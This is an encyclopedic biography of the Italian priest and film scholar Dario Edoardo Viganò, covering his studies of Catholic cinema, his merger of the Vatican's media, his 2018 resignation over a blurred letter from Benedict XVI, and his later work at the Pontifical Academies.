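# Dario Edoardo Viganò: film scholar, Vatican media chief and vice-chancellor of two Pontifical Academies

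## Priest and film scholar, 1987 to 2013

Dario Edoardo Viganò (born 1962) is an Italian Catholic priest and film historian. He became head of the Vatican's television service in 2013 and of a new department set up to merge all the Vatican's media in 2015. He resigned as head of the department in March 2018 over his handling of a letter from the retired pope Benedict XVI. Since 2019 he has been vice-chancellor of two Pontifical Academies, one for the sciences and one for the social sciences. He is also full professor of cinema at UniNettuno University in Rome, according to his speaker profile for the Festival dell'Economia, *Dario Edoardo Viganò*.

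Dario Viganò is easy to confuse with Carlo Maria Viganò (born 1941), a retired archbishop who served as nuncio, or papal ambassador, to the United States from 2011 to 2016. In August 2018 the archbishop published a letter accusing Pope Francis of covering up allegations of sexual misconduct against a former cardinal, and in 2024 the Vatican excommunicated him for schism. Both men made headlines in 2018, five months apart. Catholic-Hierarchy's *Father Dario Edoardo Viganò*, an entry in a database of Catholic clergy, lists Dario as a priest of Milan, not a bishop.

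The Holy See is the central government of the Catholic Church, headed by the pope, who governs through a set of departments called the Roman Curia. Each department is called a dicastery, and its head usually has the title of prefect. "Monsignor" is an honorary title for some priests. Viganò has held it since 2004, when he became a Chaplain of His Holiness.

### From Milan to Rome

Viganò was born in Rio de Janeiro to a family from Brianza, the district north of Milan, according to IHU (2018), a Brazilian Jesuit institute. Cardinal Carlo Maria Martini, the archbishop of Milan, ordained him in the city's cathedral on 13 June 1987.

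Some online biographies add that he had studied philosophy and theology at the University of Milan. The theology part is doubtful, because Milan is a state university and Italy closed the theology faculties of its state universities in 1873; future priests normally study theology in a seminary. *Monsignor Dario Edoardo Viganò*, a speaker's biography from Vatican Conference 2018, is the fullest English account of his career and starts his academic record in 1993, with a degree from the Salesian Pontifical University in Rome. He stayed on at the university's institute for social communication to write a doctorate about the Church and cinema in Milan. During and after those years he did related work in the Milan archdiocese's communications office, mostly on cinema and parish halls.

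Viganò's curriculum vitae dates his doctorate to 1995, while the 2018 biography and a shorter version of it, Vatican Conference 2021's *Monsignor Dario Edoardo Viganò*, give 1997. The best evidence is the library record of *Chiesa e cinema* (1997) ("Church and Cinema"), a printed extract from the dissertation and number 381 in the university's thesis series. Pontifical universities commonly confer the doctorate only after the candidate has published at least part of the thesis, so he may well have defended it in 1995 and received the degree two years later. The safer date is 1997. The period he studied is also uncertain, because the title gives 1894 to 1979 and the cataloguer's subject heading gives 1894 to 1929. One of these is probably an error, and the title is more likely to be right.

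He began teaching at about the same time. From 1997 to 1999 he taught media ethics at the Catholic University in Milan. From 1998 to 2005 he taught semiotics, the study of signs and their meaning, at LUMSA, a Catholic university in Rome. His courses there included one on film and another on business communication. He lectured on cinema in the political science department of LUISS, a private university in Rome, from 2005 to 2015.

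He taught mainly at the Pontifical Lateran University, where he had started by 2000 and was a full professor from 2009 to 2013. From 2006 to 2012 he was also dean of its Redemptor Hominis institute, which specialises in pastoral studies. From 2004 to 2012 he and the film theorist Francesco Casetti directed an online course for people who organise communication and culture in Italian dioceses and parishes.

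### Parish cinemas and their historians

Before 2013, Viganò wrote archival history of the Church's film policy and used semiotics to study how a film steers its viewer. In 2002 he edited *Cinema e Chiesa*, a collection of official Church documents on film. He also wrote about audiences and ethics, often for general Catholic readers. His early co-written books include *La televisione in famiglia* (1995), which compares programmes for family viewing, and *I figli e la televisione* (1996), on children and television.

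*Un cinema ogni campanile* ("A Cinema for Every Bell Tower"), which Viganò published in 1997, is about the parish cinemas of Milan. The city was a sensible place to study because Catholics there founded a consortium of cinema users in October 1926, the first attempt to run Catholic film exhibition from above, according to the chronology in De Berti (2017), in *I cattolici nella fabbrica del cinema e dei media*. In January 1928 the consortium launched the *Rivista del Cinematografo*, a magazine that Viganò would edit some 75 years later. Its first editor was a Milanese priest, Carlo Canziani.

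Mosconi (2018) explains in *Davanti allo schermo* that Catholic film policy aimed to limit the harm that films might do to mass audiences and to teach those audiences to watch critically. To limit harm, a national commission decided which films parish halls could show, and with what cuts. Regional and diocesan commissions then made their own assessments. To teach critical viewing, Catholic groups ran the *cineforum*, a screening followed by a debate on the film's themes, its morals and finally its style.

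The commission did not approve enough films to fill a regular programme, so parish priests also showed unapproved ones. They held more weekly screenings than the rules allowed, neglected the compulsory quota of Italian films, and advertised beyond the immediate surroundings of the hall. Commercial cinema owners protested, and bishops sent reprimands. Mosconi describes the *Rivista* as one of the places where the parish and commercial cinema trades negotiated. The number of parish cinemas grew enormously in the 1950s and later declined. *History and Analysis of the Management of a Catholic Cinema Theatre* traces this rise and decline through a single hall, the Coassini.

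Gian Piero Brunetta, who wrote the first studies of the Church's response to cinema in the 1970s, saw a head-on conflict in which the Church rejected cinema along with the rest of modern life. Casetti and others later described a negotiation instead, in which the clergy came to accept the new medium by regulating it, first controlling the programme and then judging the content of each film. Casetti and Silvio Alovisio made that case in an essay in *Attraverso lo schermo* ("Through the Screen", 2006), a three-volume history of cinema and Catholic culture in Italy. Viganò edited the volumes with the media scholar Ruggero Eugeni, and the Ente dello Spettacolo, the Catholic film organisation that Viganò then chaired, published them.

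This is his most discussed work among other historians. De Berti calls it a notable step forward, chiefly as cultural history, and credits the editors with drawing attention to neglected subjects such as religious television. He thinks the next advance came from Tomaso Subini, a film historian in Milan who led a systematic search of the archives and put the documents in a database. Mosconi agrees that the newer research is more detailed, partly because of this archival work and partly because Church historians and film historians now work together more.

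In their introduction, Eugeni and Viganò wrote that the overall impression was of "a unitary project pursued with different means". De Berti and his contributors also disagree with them on this point, holding that no person or institution can represent Italian Catholics as a whole. Some worked in Church bodies, some in the state, and some were dissidents. The reception of *Fabiola* (1949), a costly historical epic from a Catholic production company, supports their view. The journal of the international Catholic film office, OCIC, reviewed it warmly, while the Italian Church's own film centre had grave reservations about scenes it found too sensual.

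della Maggiore and Subini (2018), in *Catholicism and Cinema*, go further. They argue that the Church's acceptance of cinema moved by slow advances and abrupt retreats, and that the treatment of sexuality in particular undermines the "reassuring syntheses" of the negotiation approach. Their target is Casetti's school. They name Viganò only as an editor, but the objection applies just as well to his talk of a unitary project, and the *Fabiola* quarrel suggests they have a point. He did not stand apart from the newer work: Mosconi's collection has an essay by him on how Vatican officials drafted a 1971 document on the media, part of his later archive research.

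His history of the Church's own thinking, *La Chiesa nel tempo dei media* (2008), had a more popular reception. It has 355 pages in five parts, one for each decade from the 1960s. In the introduction, he called it necessary, even urgent, for Christians to stop shirking the effort of understanding late modernity. The reviewer for Città Nuova (2016), a Catholic magazine, found the book clear and incisive, but the review is short and friendly and offers little to scholars.

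### Pasolini's Gospel, from page to screen

The semiotic side of Viganò's work is easiest to follow in his article on films about Jesus, *As faces de Jesus no cinema* ("The Faces of Jesus in Cinema") (Viganò, 2011). He borrows the linguist Roman Jakobson's term "intersemiotic translation", which means turning words into nonverbal signs. A director who films a gospel has to supply faces, landscapes and camera angles that the evangelist never specified, so every version is an interpretation. Viganò thinks the director should be faithful to both the source text and the audience.

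His worked example is Pier Paolo Pasolini's *The Gospel According to St. Matthew* (1964). He starts with the title, because a title is viewers' first contact with a film and shapes what they expect to feel and understand. The Italian title, *Il Vangelo secondo Matteo*, identifies the story as one evangelist's version of events, and the credits name the printed edition of Matthew that Pasolini used. For Viganò, even the credit for the actor who voices Christ helps signal that the film is a rewriting of a specific text.

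He then turns to Franco Zeffirelli's *Jesus of Nazareth* (1977) for comparison. As its title suggests, the film tells a single life story, which Zeffirelli made by blending the sources. Viganò thinks this loses a distinctive feature of the New Testament, which has several accounts of Jesus from different points of view.

Viganò then turns to the images. Pasolini set the story in southern Italy and used non-professional actors. He alternated handheld shots with compositions that recall fifteenth-century painting, and he filmed the lepers and the crucifixion without the sentimentality of devotional pictures. Viganò contrasts this with Hollywood's lives of Christ and faults George Stevens's *The Greatest Story Ever Told* (1965) for lapsing into the flabby imagery of holy cards. He argues that Pasolini, an unbeliever, stripped the story of its ornaments by bringing the profane into the sacred.

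The analysis of the title is neat and persuasive, but the treatment of the audience is weaker. Half of the double fidelity is owed to viewers, yet Viganò infers their response from the film itself and offers no evidence of how actual viewers responded. He also slips from semiotics into theology, as when he writes that the death on the cross calls for a way of looking that becomes "listening". A believer may find that true, but it doesn't follow from semiotics.

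The article's second subject is the *figura Christi*, a character from another time and place who takes on features of Christ. Viganò finds one in the sick young priest of Robert Bresson's *Diary of a Country Priest* (1951), who can stomach only bread and wine, and another in Clint Eastwood's embittered veteran in *Gran Torino* (2008), who gives his life for a neighbour. He compares such films to parables, which make their point through an image and lose it if the image is replaced with an abstract lesson.

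Viganò puts Pasolini's short film *La ricotta* (1963) in this group. Its hero, Stracci, is a starving man who dies of indigestion on a cross during the shooting of a film about the Passion. Viganò treats Stracci as another Christ, and writes that critics were hostile at first but came to see the film as one of modern cinema's most intense portrayals of Christ.

Eleven years later he praised a book by Subini that is hard to reconcile with that reading. Subini had argued that Pasolini deliberately made *La ricotta* anti-Catholic and meant it to mock Christian symbols. Viganò (2022), reviewing the book for the newspaper *Il Sole 24 Ore*, called the research rigorous and dismissed attempts to force the two Pasolini films into one coherent religious vision. He did not mention his earlier article. The two positions may be compatible, since a film can insult Christian symbols and still give its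 victim the role of Christ, but he has not explained how.

The review also supplies some of the history missing from the semiotic analysis. An Italian court had convicted Pasolini of insulting the state religion in *La ricotta*. According to Subini, the conviction frightened him into changing course, and he made an entirely orthodox film about Matthew's gospel. He visited the patriarch of Venice, whose approval he needed for a Catholic prize at the city's film festival, and agreed to restore a sequence he had cut, because the OCIC jury made this a condition. Catholic film organisations were losing the influence they had enjoyed in the 1950s and wanted the prestige. The audience to which Pasolini was being "faithful" therefore included a jury that set its own conditions, which an analysis of the title could not have revealed.

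### The film foundation

Viganò also worked in the film world, as president of the Ente dello Spettacolo from 2004 to 2013. The organization dates from 1946 and became a foundation, the Fondazione Ente dello Spettacolo, during his tenure. He edited its long-running magazine, *Rivista del Cinematografo*. The foundation also published an annual report on the Italian film market.

The presidency brought him other posts. Vatican Conference 2018 lists him as president of the Italian bishops' commission for evaluating films, the modern counterpart of the body that once vetted titles for parish halls. For several years he held that post while also serving on a culture ministry subcommittee, where he sat from 2006 to 2011. The subcommittee decided which Italian feature films deserved recognition as being of "cultural interest", a status that mattered for public funding.

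From 2008 to 2012 he was responsible for the national film archive and for publishing at the Centro Sperimentale di Cinematografia, the state film school in Rome. The English biography gives his title there as "director", which almost certainly means a member of the board.

On 22 January 2013 Benedict XVI appointed Viganò to run the Vatican Television Center, the service that films the pope. The Holy See Press Office (2013) described him as a priest of Milan who taught at Redemptor Hominis, but did not mention the film foundation. Catholic News Agency (2013) called him a "cinema expert".

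## Running and merging the Vatican's media, 2013 to 2018

### The Vatican Television Center

The Vatican Television Center (CTV) filmed the pope and kept a video archive, but the Vatican never meant it to be a conventional television station, as The Catholic Herald (2026) explains. The Vatican allowed only its own crews to film papal events live on its territory and gave the international media a feed, so the rest of the world mostly saw what CTV chose to show.

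Viganò had been in charge of CTV for less than three weeks when Benedict XVI announced that he would resign. No pope had resigned for almost six centuries, and CTV had to work out how to film the event. Viganò directed the coverage of Benedict leaving the Vatican by helicopter on 28 February 2013. According to America Magazine, the coverage made him internationally known. Thirteen days later, CTV filmed Francis's first appearance as pope.

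CTV also began using new formats under Viganò. In April 2014, CTV and its commercial partners filmed Francis's canonisation of John XXIII and John Paul II in 3D and in Ultra HD, which has four times the pixels of ordinary high definition. Cinemas showed the 3D version live.

Viganò probably left CTV in June 2015, when Francis promoted him. An America Magazine article gives that date for the promotion but also says he spent three years at CTV, which would mean he stayed until January 2016. The article most likely rounded up from two and a half years.

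### Nine bodies, one department

The reform began before Viganò took charge of it. Lord Patten, a former chairman of the BBC Trust, led a committee that reviewed the Vatican's media. In May 2015 he called their structures unfit for the digital age, according to National Catholic Register's *New Secretariat Is Vatican’s Latest Attempt to Improve Communications*. A second group, led by Viganò, turned the committee's findings into a plan, and the cardinals advising Francis on Curia reform approved it.

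Francis (2015) then ordered nine bodies to merge into a new department, in *For the Establishment of the Secretariat for Communication*. The law is dated 27 June 2015, and the Secretariat started work two days later with Viganò as its first prefect and Lucio Ruiz, who had run the Vatican's internet service, as his deputy. CBCEW's *Pope Establishes new Secretariat for Communications* also lists Paolo Nusiner, who came from the Italian Catholic newspaper *Avvenire*, as director general.

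In its first six months the Secretariat absorbed the press office, the internet service and the Pontifical Council for Social Communications, which prepared papal messages on the media and dealt with bishops' conferences. Vatican Radio and CTV came next. That left the newspaper *L'Osservatore Romano*, the photographic service, the printing press and the publishing house. In April 2016 Viganò planned to bring in these four during 2017 and to use 2018 for a review (Crux, 2016). The timetable slipped, and Francis said in a May 2017 speech that the newspaper would join at the start of 2018 (Vatican, 2017).

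Francis (2016), in *Statutes of the Secretariat for Communication*, gave the department five offices to handle general affairs, editorial work, the press, technology, and theology and pastoral work. Until a body had fully merged into the department, it kept its own rules but had to follow the prefect's directions.

Viganò's authority had limits. Catholic News Agency reported that a letter of 21 December 2015 from Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the secretary of state, kept the press office's official bulletin under the control of the Secretariat of State, the senior department of the Curia. The statutes also required the press office to consult the Secretariat before giving journalists official answers. The Secretariat continued to supervise political articles in *L'Osservatore Romano*.

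Viganò called the merged newsroom a "content hub". Under the old system, each outlet followed a story from start to finish alone, and the newspaper and the radio made separate translations of the pope's speeches. In the hub, journalists from all the outlets would discuss the day's news together and share material. Each outlet would then tell the story in its own way, on air, on video, on the web or on Twitter. He wanted Vatican Radio's language sections to be the "beating heart" of the system, producing text and podcasts for a single website.

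Viganò hoped to open the website by Easter 2017, but Vatican News did not go online until that December. He ran the editorial side himself. The post of editorial director, created in 2016, stayed empty until nine months after he resigned.

The founding law and the statutes give no budget or headcount, so the available figures come from Viganò and reporters. Crux counted more than 650 full-time staff. Viganò spoke of "700 people, 700 families, 700 paths" in National Catholic Register's *Vatican Official Outlines Communications Reform*. Most of them worked for Vatican Radio, and more than half were foreigners, from about 40 countries.

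Francis decreed that nobody should lose their job. Instead the Secretariat retrained staff and sent some to take master's degrees in business administration and communications. It also moved extra staff to the press office, which used to close at 2 p.m. and now answered journalists for five more hours a day. Viganò told Vatican Radio that some 400 people took part in more than 140 meetings about the reform in the first year (Bordoni 2016).

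Viganò told America Magazine that the Secretariat had saved three million euros, partly by emailing the daily press bulletin instead of printing it. It is hard to say whether that was a lot without knowing the total budget. The bigger problem is that he had promised substantial cuts while keeping the services and the staff. Ending duplicated work doesn't reduce the wage bill if everyone who did it stays, so large savings would have had to wait for people to retire.

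### Disney, the radio and the critics

In arguing for the merger, Viganò said that about 85% of people now used mobile devices to access the media, and that the Vatican was wrong to assume anyone was listening. He said the Vatican had been "inexistent for the public," and cited the election of Francis, when most people who wanted to know who Jorge Mario Bergoglio was looked him up on Wikipedia.

Viganò also argued that good intentions were no excuse for waste, because the Vatican's media spent money that Catholics had given to the Church, often for the poor. He blamed the old managers for an attitude of "better small but mine", which he called a disaster.

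The comparison with Disney caught the most attention, and some people laughed at it. Domingues (2017), interviewing Viganò for the Brazilian Catholic newspaper *O São Paulo*, objected that Disney exists to make money. "So what?" he replied, adding that making money was a company's first moral duty. But he wanted to copy only the way Disney produces content that several outlets can share and deliver on many platforms, which he thought the Vatican could also do.

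That is a sensible way to run a newsroom, even without Disney as a justification. His wider remarks about money are harder to follow. He told Domingues that "if we lose money, we shut down", because otherwise the Church would be robbing the poor. But in the same answer he said that institutional communication is an investment and so cannot count as a loss. Much of what the Vatican's media do is institutional communication, so it is unclear how often the rule about shutting down could apply.

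Viganò had also written about Francis as a communicator, notably in *Fratelli e sorelle, buonasera* (2016), whose title repeats the pope's first words from the balcony of St Peter's. He told Domingues that Francis uses few words and that people believe them because of how he lives. If so, pictures and short clips will convey more of this pope's message than long printed texts, which is another reason to build the system around digital media.

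Vatican Radio had the most to lose from the merger. *Francis accepts resignation of Vatican's communications czar after Benedict letter scandal* (McElwee, 2018) describes Viganò as a divisive figure among his staff, some of whom quietly disagreed with giving up the famous Vatican Radio name for Vatican News and with ending radio broadcasts outside Italy.

Viganò answered that over-the-air broadcasting had been a small part of Vatican Radio's work since 2000, and that the great majority of its departments were on the air for only about 12 minutes a day. He planned to keep an FM service in and around Rome and digital radio for the rest of Italy. Listeners elsewhere would get podcasts, which bishops' conferences could pass on to local stations.

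This answer is fair for countries with good internet access or their own Catholic station, but poor for listeners who have only a shortwave radio. Francis seems to have noticed this problem. In a May 2017 speech, he twice told the Secretariat's first plenary assembly that the Vatican had never abandoned shortwave, and he mentioned Africa. Three months earlier, Viganò had said that output for listeners outside Italy would not be broadcast over the air at all. Francis spoke of "rationalization", which was vague enough to fit both positions. He firmly backed Viganò on the reform as a whole and called its steps irreversible.

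Other critics worried about the outlets' independence. The Catholic Herald's writer argues that the old outlets differed by design, and considers some friction between them healthy. Vatican Radio was only semi-official and almost never had to ask permission, though it sometimes had to apologise, while *L'Osservatore Romano* spoke for the Secretariat of State. A CathNews columnist similarly praised *L'Osservatore Romano* as perhaps the Vatican's last bulwark against propaganda and spin.

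The statutes put all editorial policy under one office, so Viganò's critics were reasonably worried about who would decide what the Vatican's journalists may say. His complaint about small-minded managers doesn't really address that worry, because he was talking about cost and efficiency.

Sandro Magister, a veteran Vatican journalist and frequent critic of Francis, went further in *L'Espresso* in February 2017, calling Viganò a failed reformer with all the Vatican media against him. His verdict on the reform was premature, since Vatican News did not yet exist, but Viganò himself admitted to "some resistance" despite hundreds of hours of meetings.

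### The letter from Benedict XVI

Early in 2017, a Commonweal columnist criticized a papal message on the media for failing to condemn deliberate lying, and blamed Viganò. The next year's message condemned deliberate lying and called "fake news" evil. Within weeks, people were accusing Viganò's department of spreading fake news.

On 12 January 2018 Viganò wrote to Benedict XVI and enclosed *The Theology of Pope Francis*, a series of eleven short books from the Vatican's publishing house. According to *Retired pope says criticism against Pope Francis is 'foolish prejudice'* (Arocho Esteves, 2018), Viganò later told the audience at the launch that he had asked Benedict for "a page or a page and a half of dense theology" about the books.

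Benedict's reply is dated 7 February. *Vatican Reveals Full Text of Benedict XVI's Letter to Msgr. Viganò* (Pentin, 2018) gives a full English translation. Benedict applauded the series for opposing the "foolish prejudice" that Francis lacked theological training and that Benedict had been a mere theorist. He wrote that the books helped readers see the inner continuity between the two pontificates. But he declined to write about them, explaining that he had only ever commented on books he had read properly and that, for physical reasons and because of other commitments, he could not read these in the near future.

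Benedict then added, "only as an aside", that he was surprised to find Peter Hünermann among the authors. He wrote that Hünermann, a retired professor at Tübingen, had led "anti-papal initiatives" during Benedict's pontificate and had played a major part in the Cologne Declaration, a 1989 protest by theologians against John Paul II's use of his authority. Benedict connected the declaration with John Paul's encyclical *Veritatis splendor*, which must be a slip, because the encyclical dates from 1993.

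The launch took place on 12 March, the eve of the fifth anniversary of Francis's election, in the Sala Marconi of Palazzo Pio, as Tornielli (2018) reported. Viganò told the audience that he had asked Benedict for a theological text and had received a beautiful, personal letter instead. He read out the praise and the lines in which Benedict began to explain why he could not write about the books, but not the paragraph about Hünermann.

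The Secretariat's press release disclosed less of Benedict's letter than people in the room had heard. It quoted the praise but left out both his admission that he had not read the books and the paragraph about Hünermann, as Catholic News Agency (2018) found. The Secretariat also sent out a photograph of the letter. Somebody had blurred the last two lines of the first page, where the refusal begins, and a stack of the books covered the whole second page except for Benedict's signature. Many news organisations published the quotations, which gave the impression that Benedict had read the series and endorsed it.

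On Wednesday 14 March the Vatican admitted to the Associated Press that it had blurred the two lines. The agency's *Vatican doctors photo of Benedict's praise for Francis* (2018) quotes its rule against digitally adding anything to a photograph or removing anything from it. The rule is especially important at the Vatican because the press depends on Vatican photographers for events it cannot attend. A spokesman who would not give his name offered no reason for the blurring except that the Vatican had never intended to release the whole letter. The same day the *National Catholic Register* asked to see Viganò's own letter to Benedict, and three days later it still had no answer.

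On Thursday unnamed Vatican sources denied that anyone had hidden or manipulated anything. They told ANSA that the photograph was "clearly artistic" and that Viganò had read the blurred part aloud (*No manipulation of Benedict letter*, 2018). He had indeed read it aloud, which counts against the idea that he meant to deceive the journalists present, but readers who had seen only the photograph and the press release had not heard it. By then conservative Catholics were demanding the full text under the hashtag #releasetheletter.

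The Secretariat published the full letter on Saturday 17 March, making the passage about Hünermann public. According to Vatican News' *Full text of Pope emeritus Benedict's letter released* (2018), the Secretariat said in a statement that the letter was confidential, that Viganò had read aloud only the parts relevant to the launch, and that it had left out the remarks on contributors out of discretion, not to censor Benedict.

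The paragraph about Hünermann may have been omitted out of discretion, because it would have embarrassed a living author at the launch of his book. Discretion doesn't explain the two blurred lines, which mention no contributor and which Viganò had already read aloud to reporters. Somebody probably wanted the picture to contain only praise, but that is an inference, and the Vatican did not say who had ordered the blurring.

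Benedict wrote that he refused because he had not read the books. WHYY's *Vatican bows to pressure, releases retired pope's letter* (2018) infers another motive, treating his complaint about Hünermann as the "real explanation". That may be right, since the letter's closing request that Viganò understand the refusal comes directly after the complaint.

McElwee (2018) reported that Massimo Faggioli, a Church historian at Villanova University, thought Viganò's mistake was asking for Benedict's approval at all. In Faggioli's view, Benedict always said frankly what he thought, nobody had needed his opinion, and Viganò had no obligation to consult a retired pope who had promised to withdraw from public life.

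Viganò wrote his resignation letter on 19 March. He told Francis that controversies about his work had, "beyond my intentions", destabilised the reform, and he asked to step aside so that his presence would not delay or block it. A commentary carried by IHU (2018) notes that he never mentions Benedict XVI's letter or the photograph of it, and offers no self-criticism.

Francis accepted Viganò's resignation on 21 March, "not without some struggle", and mentioned their recent meetings. He asked Viganò to stay in the department as assessor, a new post advising the next prefect. Burke (2018), in *Declaration of the Director of the Holy See Press Office, Greg Burke*, announced the resignation in two sentences and named Ruiz interim head. The Vatican also published both men's letters, which was unusual.

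It is uncertain whether Viganò chose to resign or Francis forced him out. An unnamed Vatican source cited in Malay Mail (2018) said that Viganò had been told to offer his resignation. Paolo Rodari of *La Repubblica*, whose article IHU translated, wrote that Benedict's most loyal supporters had moved against Viganò, including some who were not hostile to Francis. The published letters are compatible with both accounts, but they show that Viganò and Francis had discussed the resignation beforehand and that Francis still wanted him to work on the reform.

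### The reform under Paolo Ruffini

In July 2018 Francis appointed Paolo Ruffini, an Italian layman and television executive, as prefect of the Dicastery for Communication, as the Secretariat was by then called. Ruffini kept the merger. That December Francis appointed Andrea Tornielli, the journalist who had reported on the book launch in March, to the vacant post of editorial director. In America Magazine (2019), Tornielli described aims similar to Viganò's. He wanted to bring the outlets together, use their people better and avoid "duplicates".

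The old names lasted longer than Vatican Radio's staff had feared. In August 2026 Kathpress' *Papst empfängt neue Kommunikationschefin Alvarado* still listed Vatican Radio alongside Vatican News, *L'Osservatore Romano* and the publishing house. *The changing face of Vatican communications* (Dulle, 2026) calls the department a "Frankenstein" of different organisations, which suggests that Viganò and Ruffini united the management more thoroughly than the outlets.

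The savings are the weakest part of the record. When María Montserrat Alvarado succeeded Ruffini on 1 November 2026, she took over one of the Holy See's largest and most expensive offices (Winfield, 2026, *Pope introduces new communications chief who shows a more informal approach*). The Vatican's financial officials have long criticised its budget and staffing, and journalists complain that it answers them slowly or not at all. Daily Compass, a conservative site, says that almost everyone finds the results of the reform unsatisfactory. The site is a hostile source, but the financial officials' complaints about costs are consistent with its criticism.

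## The academies and the Catholic film archives since 2018

### From assessor to vice-chancellor

After resigning over the letter from Benedict XVI, Viganò stayed in the communication department as assessor, a new advisory post that ranked third, after the prefect and the secretary. Christopher Altieri, a journalist who had worked in Vatican communications for more than twelve years, wrote in Catholic World Report's *The nine lives of Msgr. Dario Edoardo Viganò* (2019) that nobody really knew what Viganò did from day to day. Altieri had left at the end of 2017, before the post existed, so he was presumably relying on former colleagues. Viganò also wrote a book about the Vatican's film library, which came out in 2019.

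On 31 August 2019 Francis appointed him vice-chancellor of two Pontifical Academies, "with specific competence for the communication sector", according to the Holy See Press Office's *Appointment of vice chancellor of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences*. Catholic World Report (2019) noted that this post was also new.

The Pontifical Academy of Sciences dates from 1936 and traces its roots to the Accademia dei Lincei, a scientific society founded in Rome in 1603. The pope appoints scientists of any religion or none as members for life. Catholic-Hierarchy's *Pontifical Academy of Sciences* lists six areas of work: fundamental science, the science and technology of global problems, science for developing countries, science policy, bioethics and epistemology. John Paul II founded the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences in 1994 to bring economists, lawyers, sociologists and others into the study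 of the Church's social teaching. Both academies mainly hold conferences and publish the results.

Each academy has its own president, a scholar who leads its academic work. The two academies share a chancellor, who runs the administration. In September 2025 the president of the Academy of Sciences was Joachim von Braun, a German agricultural economist, and the chancellor of both was Cardinal Peter Turkson of Ghana, according to GCatholic's *Pontifical Academies of Sciences* (2025). Viganò ranks below the chancellor and handles communication. He is an official, not an academician, so the academies' scientific statements aren't his.

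In his column, published on the day of the appointment, Altieri complained that Francis had now twice invented a job for a man who had misled the press, and that the story was not credible, "not as parody, not even as farce". He was already a severe critic. He had written that Viganò "has a hard time telling the truth" in one of his four earlier articles on the subject listed in Catholic World Report's *Msgr. Dario Edoardo Viganò*.

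His objection has some merit, because Francis had put Viganò back in charge of communication, the field in which he had lost credibility. The Vatican announced the appointment in one sentence without giving reasons, and a public defence of it is hard to find. The best defence is probably that the job was much smaller, since at the academies Viganò would no longer control what the pope's own journalists published. He also had plenty of experience in publicising academic work.

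Viganò was still vice-chancellor in 2026, more than a year after Francis's death. On 19 June he spoke in the basilica of Aquileia at the launch of a facsimile of a fourteenth-century Bible, and AgenSIR's *Bibbia di Aquileia* (2026) called him vice-chancellor of the Academy of Sciences. That title probably omits the Academy of Social Sciences only for brevity, since the organisers of a 2024 film festival shortened it in the same way when he certainly held both posts.

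### The popes' film library

Viganò thinks historians of Catholicism need films as well as written documents. He likes the example of the film pioneer William Kennedy Laurie Dickson, who filmed Leo XIII in the Vatican gardens in 1898. In AgenSIR's interview *The Pope's visit to Cinecittà film studios*, whose English headline wrongly calls him an archbishop, Viganò says that Leo blessed the camera, its operators and, symbolically, the people who would later watch the film. A written report could record the meeting, but a historian has to see the film to judge how Leo behaved in front of the camera.

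According to Viganò, that visit began a "twofold strategy" that lasted for decades. The Church supported the new medium as a means of education, while worrying about its morals and hoping to use it to make society more Christian.

He developed the idea in *Il cinema dei Papi* (2019) ("The Popes' Cinema"), a history of the Vatican Film Library. The collection began in 1953 with reels from Pius XII's private apartment. John XXIII formally opened the library on 16 November 1959, and by its sixtieth anniversary it had about 8,000 titles. Viganò worked from largely unpublished papers in the archives of the Secretariat of State, the Dicastery for Communication and the Vatican's gendarmes.

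The library was in Palazzo San Carlo, which had housed the Vatican's wartime information office for prisoners of war. In 1948 Pius XII installed a commission on educational and religious film there, and work soon began on a small projection room that became a sort of "pope's cinema". Viganò sees the library's opening as the completion of Pius XII's policy of balancing warnings about film with encouragement, and as an early sign of the more open attitude to the media that the Second Vatican Council adopted in the 1960s.

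His method has not changed much since he analysed the credits of Pasolini's Gospel film. The first chapter opens with a page of *L'Osservatore Romano* from 11 March 1939, just over a week after Pius XII's election. The paper's film critic had found two letters on cinema that the new pope had written as a cardinal, in 1932 and 1934, and predicted that his views would stay the same. Viganò studies the photographs above the article as closely as the text. Three of them show the future pope beside Pius XI at the openings of the Vatican's telephone exchange, power station and radio station. In Viganò's view, they present the new pope as heir to a papacy keen on technology.

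This is a good close reading, but of a newspaper page rather than a film. The book is mainly an institutional history based on paper records, and it is stronger on how the popes came to keep films than on what a historian learns by watching them.

Viganò also credits his own department, the Secretariat for Communication, with encouraging research in this field since 2015, and some evidence supports this. From 2016 the Secretariat worked with the Scuola Normale Superiore, an elite university in Pisa, on Gianluca della Maggiore's research into the Holy See and cinema under Pius XII. In December 2017 it held a round table at the film library on *Miranda prorsus*, Pius XII's 1957 encyclical on film, radio and television.

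Viganò returned to the period in *Papi e media* (2023), about how the Vatican drafted Pius XI's and Pius XII's documents on the media and how people received them. The Vatican had opened its archives on Pius XII's reign to researchers in March 2020, the year after the earlier book came out.

### Francis on learning to look

Viganò interviewed Francis about cinema for *Lo sguardo: porta del cuore* ("The Gaze: Door of the Heart", 2021), a short book on Italian neorealism. The neorealists made films in the 1940s and early 1950s about poverty, war and ordinary people, often on location and with amateur actors. *La Repubblica* published a shortened version of the interview on 18 July 2021.

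Francis said he owed his knowledge of film to his parents, who took him to a neighbourhood cinema in Buenos Aires that showed up to three films in a row. They explained the films to the children beforehand, just as his mother explained the plots of operas before the family listened to them on the radio. He thought he had seen all the films with Anna Magnani and Aldo Fabrizi between the ages of ten and twelve, including Roberto Rossellini's *Rome, Open City*. Argentines had known the war mainly through immigrants' stories, and he came to understand it through these films.

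Francis also said that neorealist films can teach people how to look. Drawing on Viganò's book, he distinguished seeing, which needs only the eyes, from looking, which also needs the heart. A neorealist film records harsh facts, but it also brings the viewer close to the people in it and provokes compassion. Francis called for a "catechesis of the gaze", by which he meant training people to look at others this way. He thought this was needed even more during the pandemic, when so much contact had become virtual.

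Francis's main example was children. In Vittorio De Sica's *The Children Are Watching Us* (1943) the viewer sees adults through a child's eyes, and he said that a child's gaze forces people to examine their consciences. He connected this with the children he had met in refugee camps. His favourite film was perhaps Federico Fellini's *La strada* (1954), in which the humble Gelsomina softens a brutal man who has forgotten how to cry.

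Viganò told AgenSIR that Francis had moved somewhat beyond a Catholic tradition that distrusted neorealism for showing evil on screen. That seems right, but in the interview Francis was describing what the films had done for him, with his parents there to explain them. He acknowledged that much depends on the viewer, who may come for escape, laughter or fear. If so, watching the films isn't enough to learn from them, and the *cineforum*, a Catholic invention that adds a debate after the screening, seems sensible.

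At the end of the conversation, Francis said that audiovisual records had become a permanent complement to written ones, that they were fragile, and that the Church had to do more to look after them. Viganò asked whether this might mean setting up something alongside the Vatican's Archive and Library. Francis answered that he had in mind a central archive for the historical recordings of the Holy See and the universal Church, and suggested calling it a *Mediateca*. He plainly endorsed the idea, but it is unclear which of them had it first, because Viganò's question already suggested part of it.

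### CAST and Fondazione MAC

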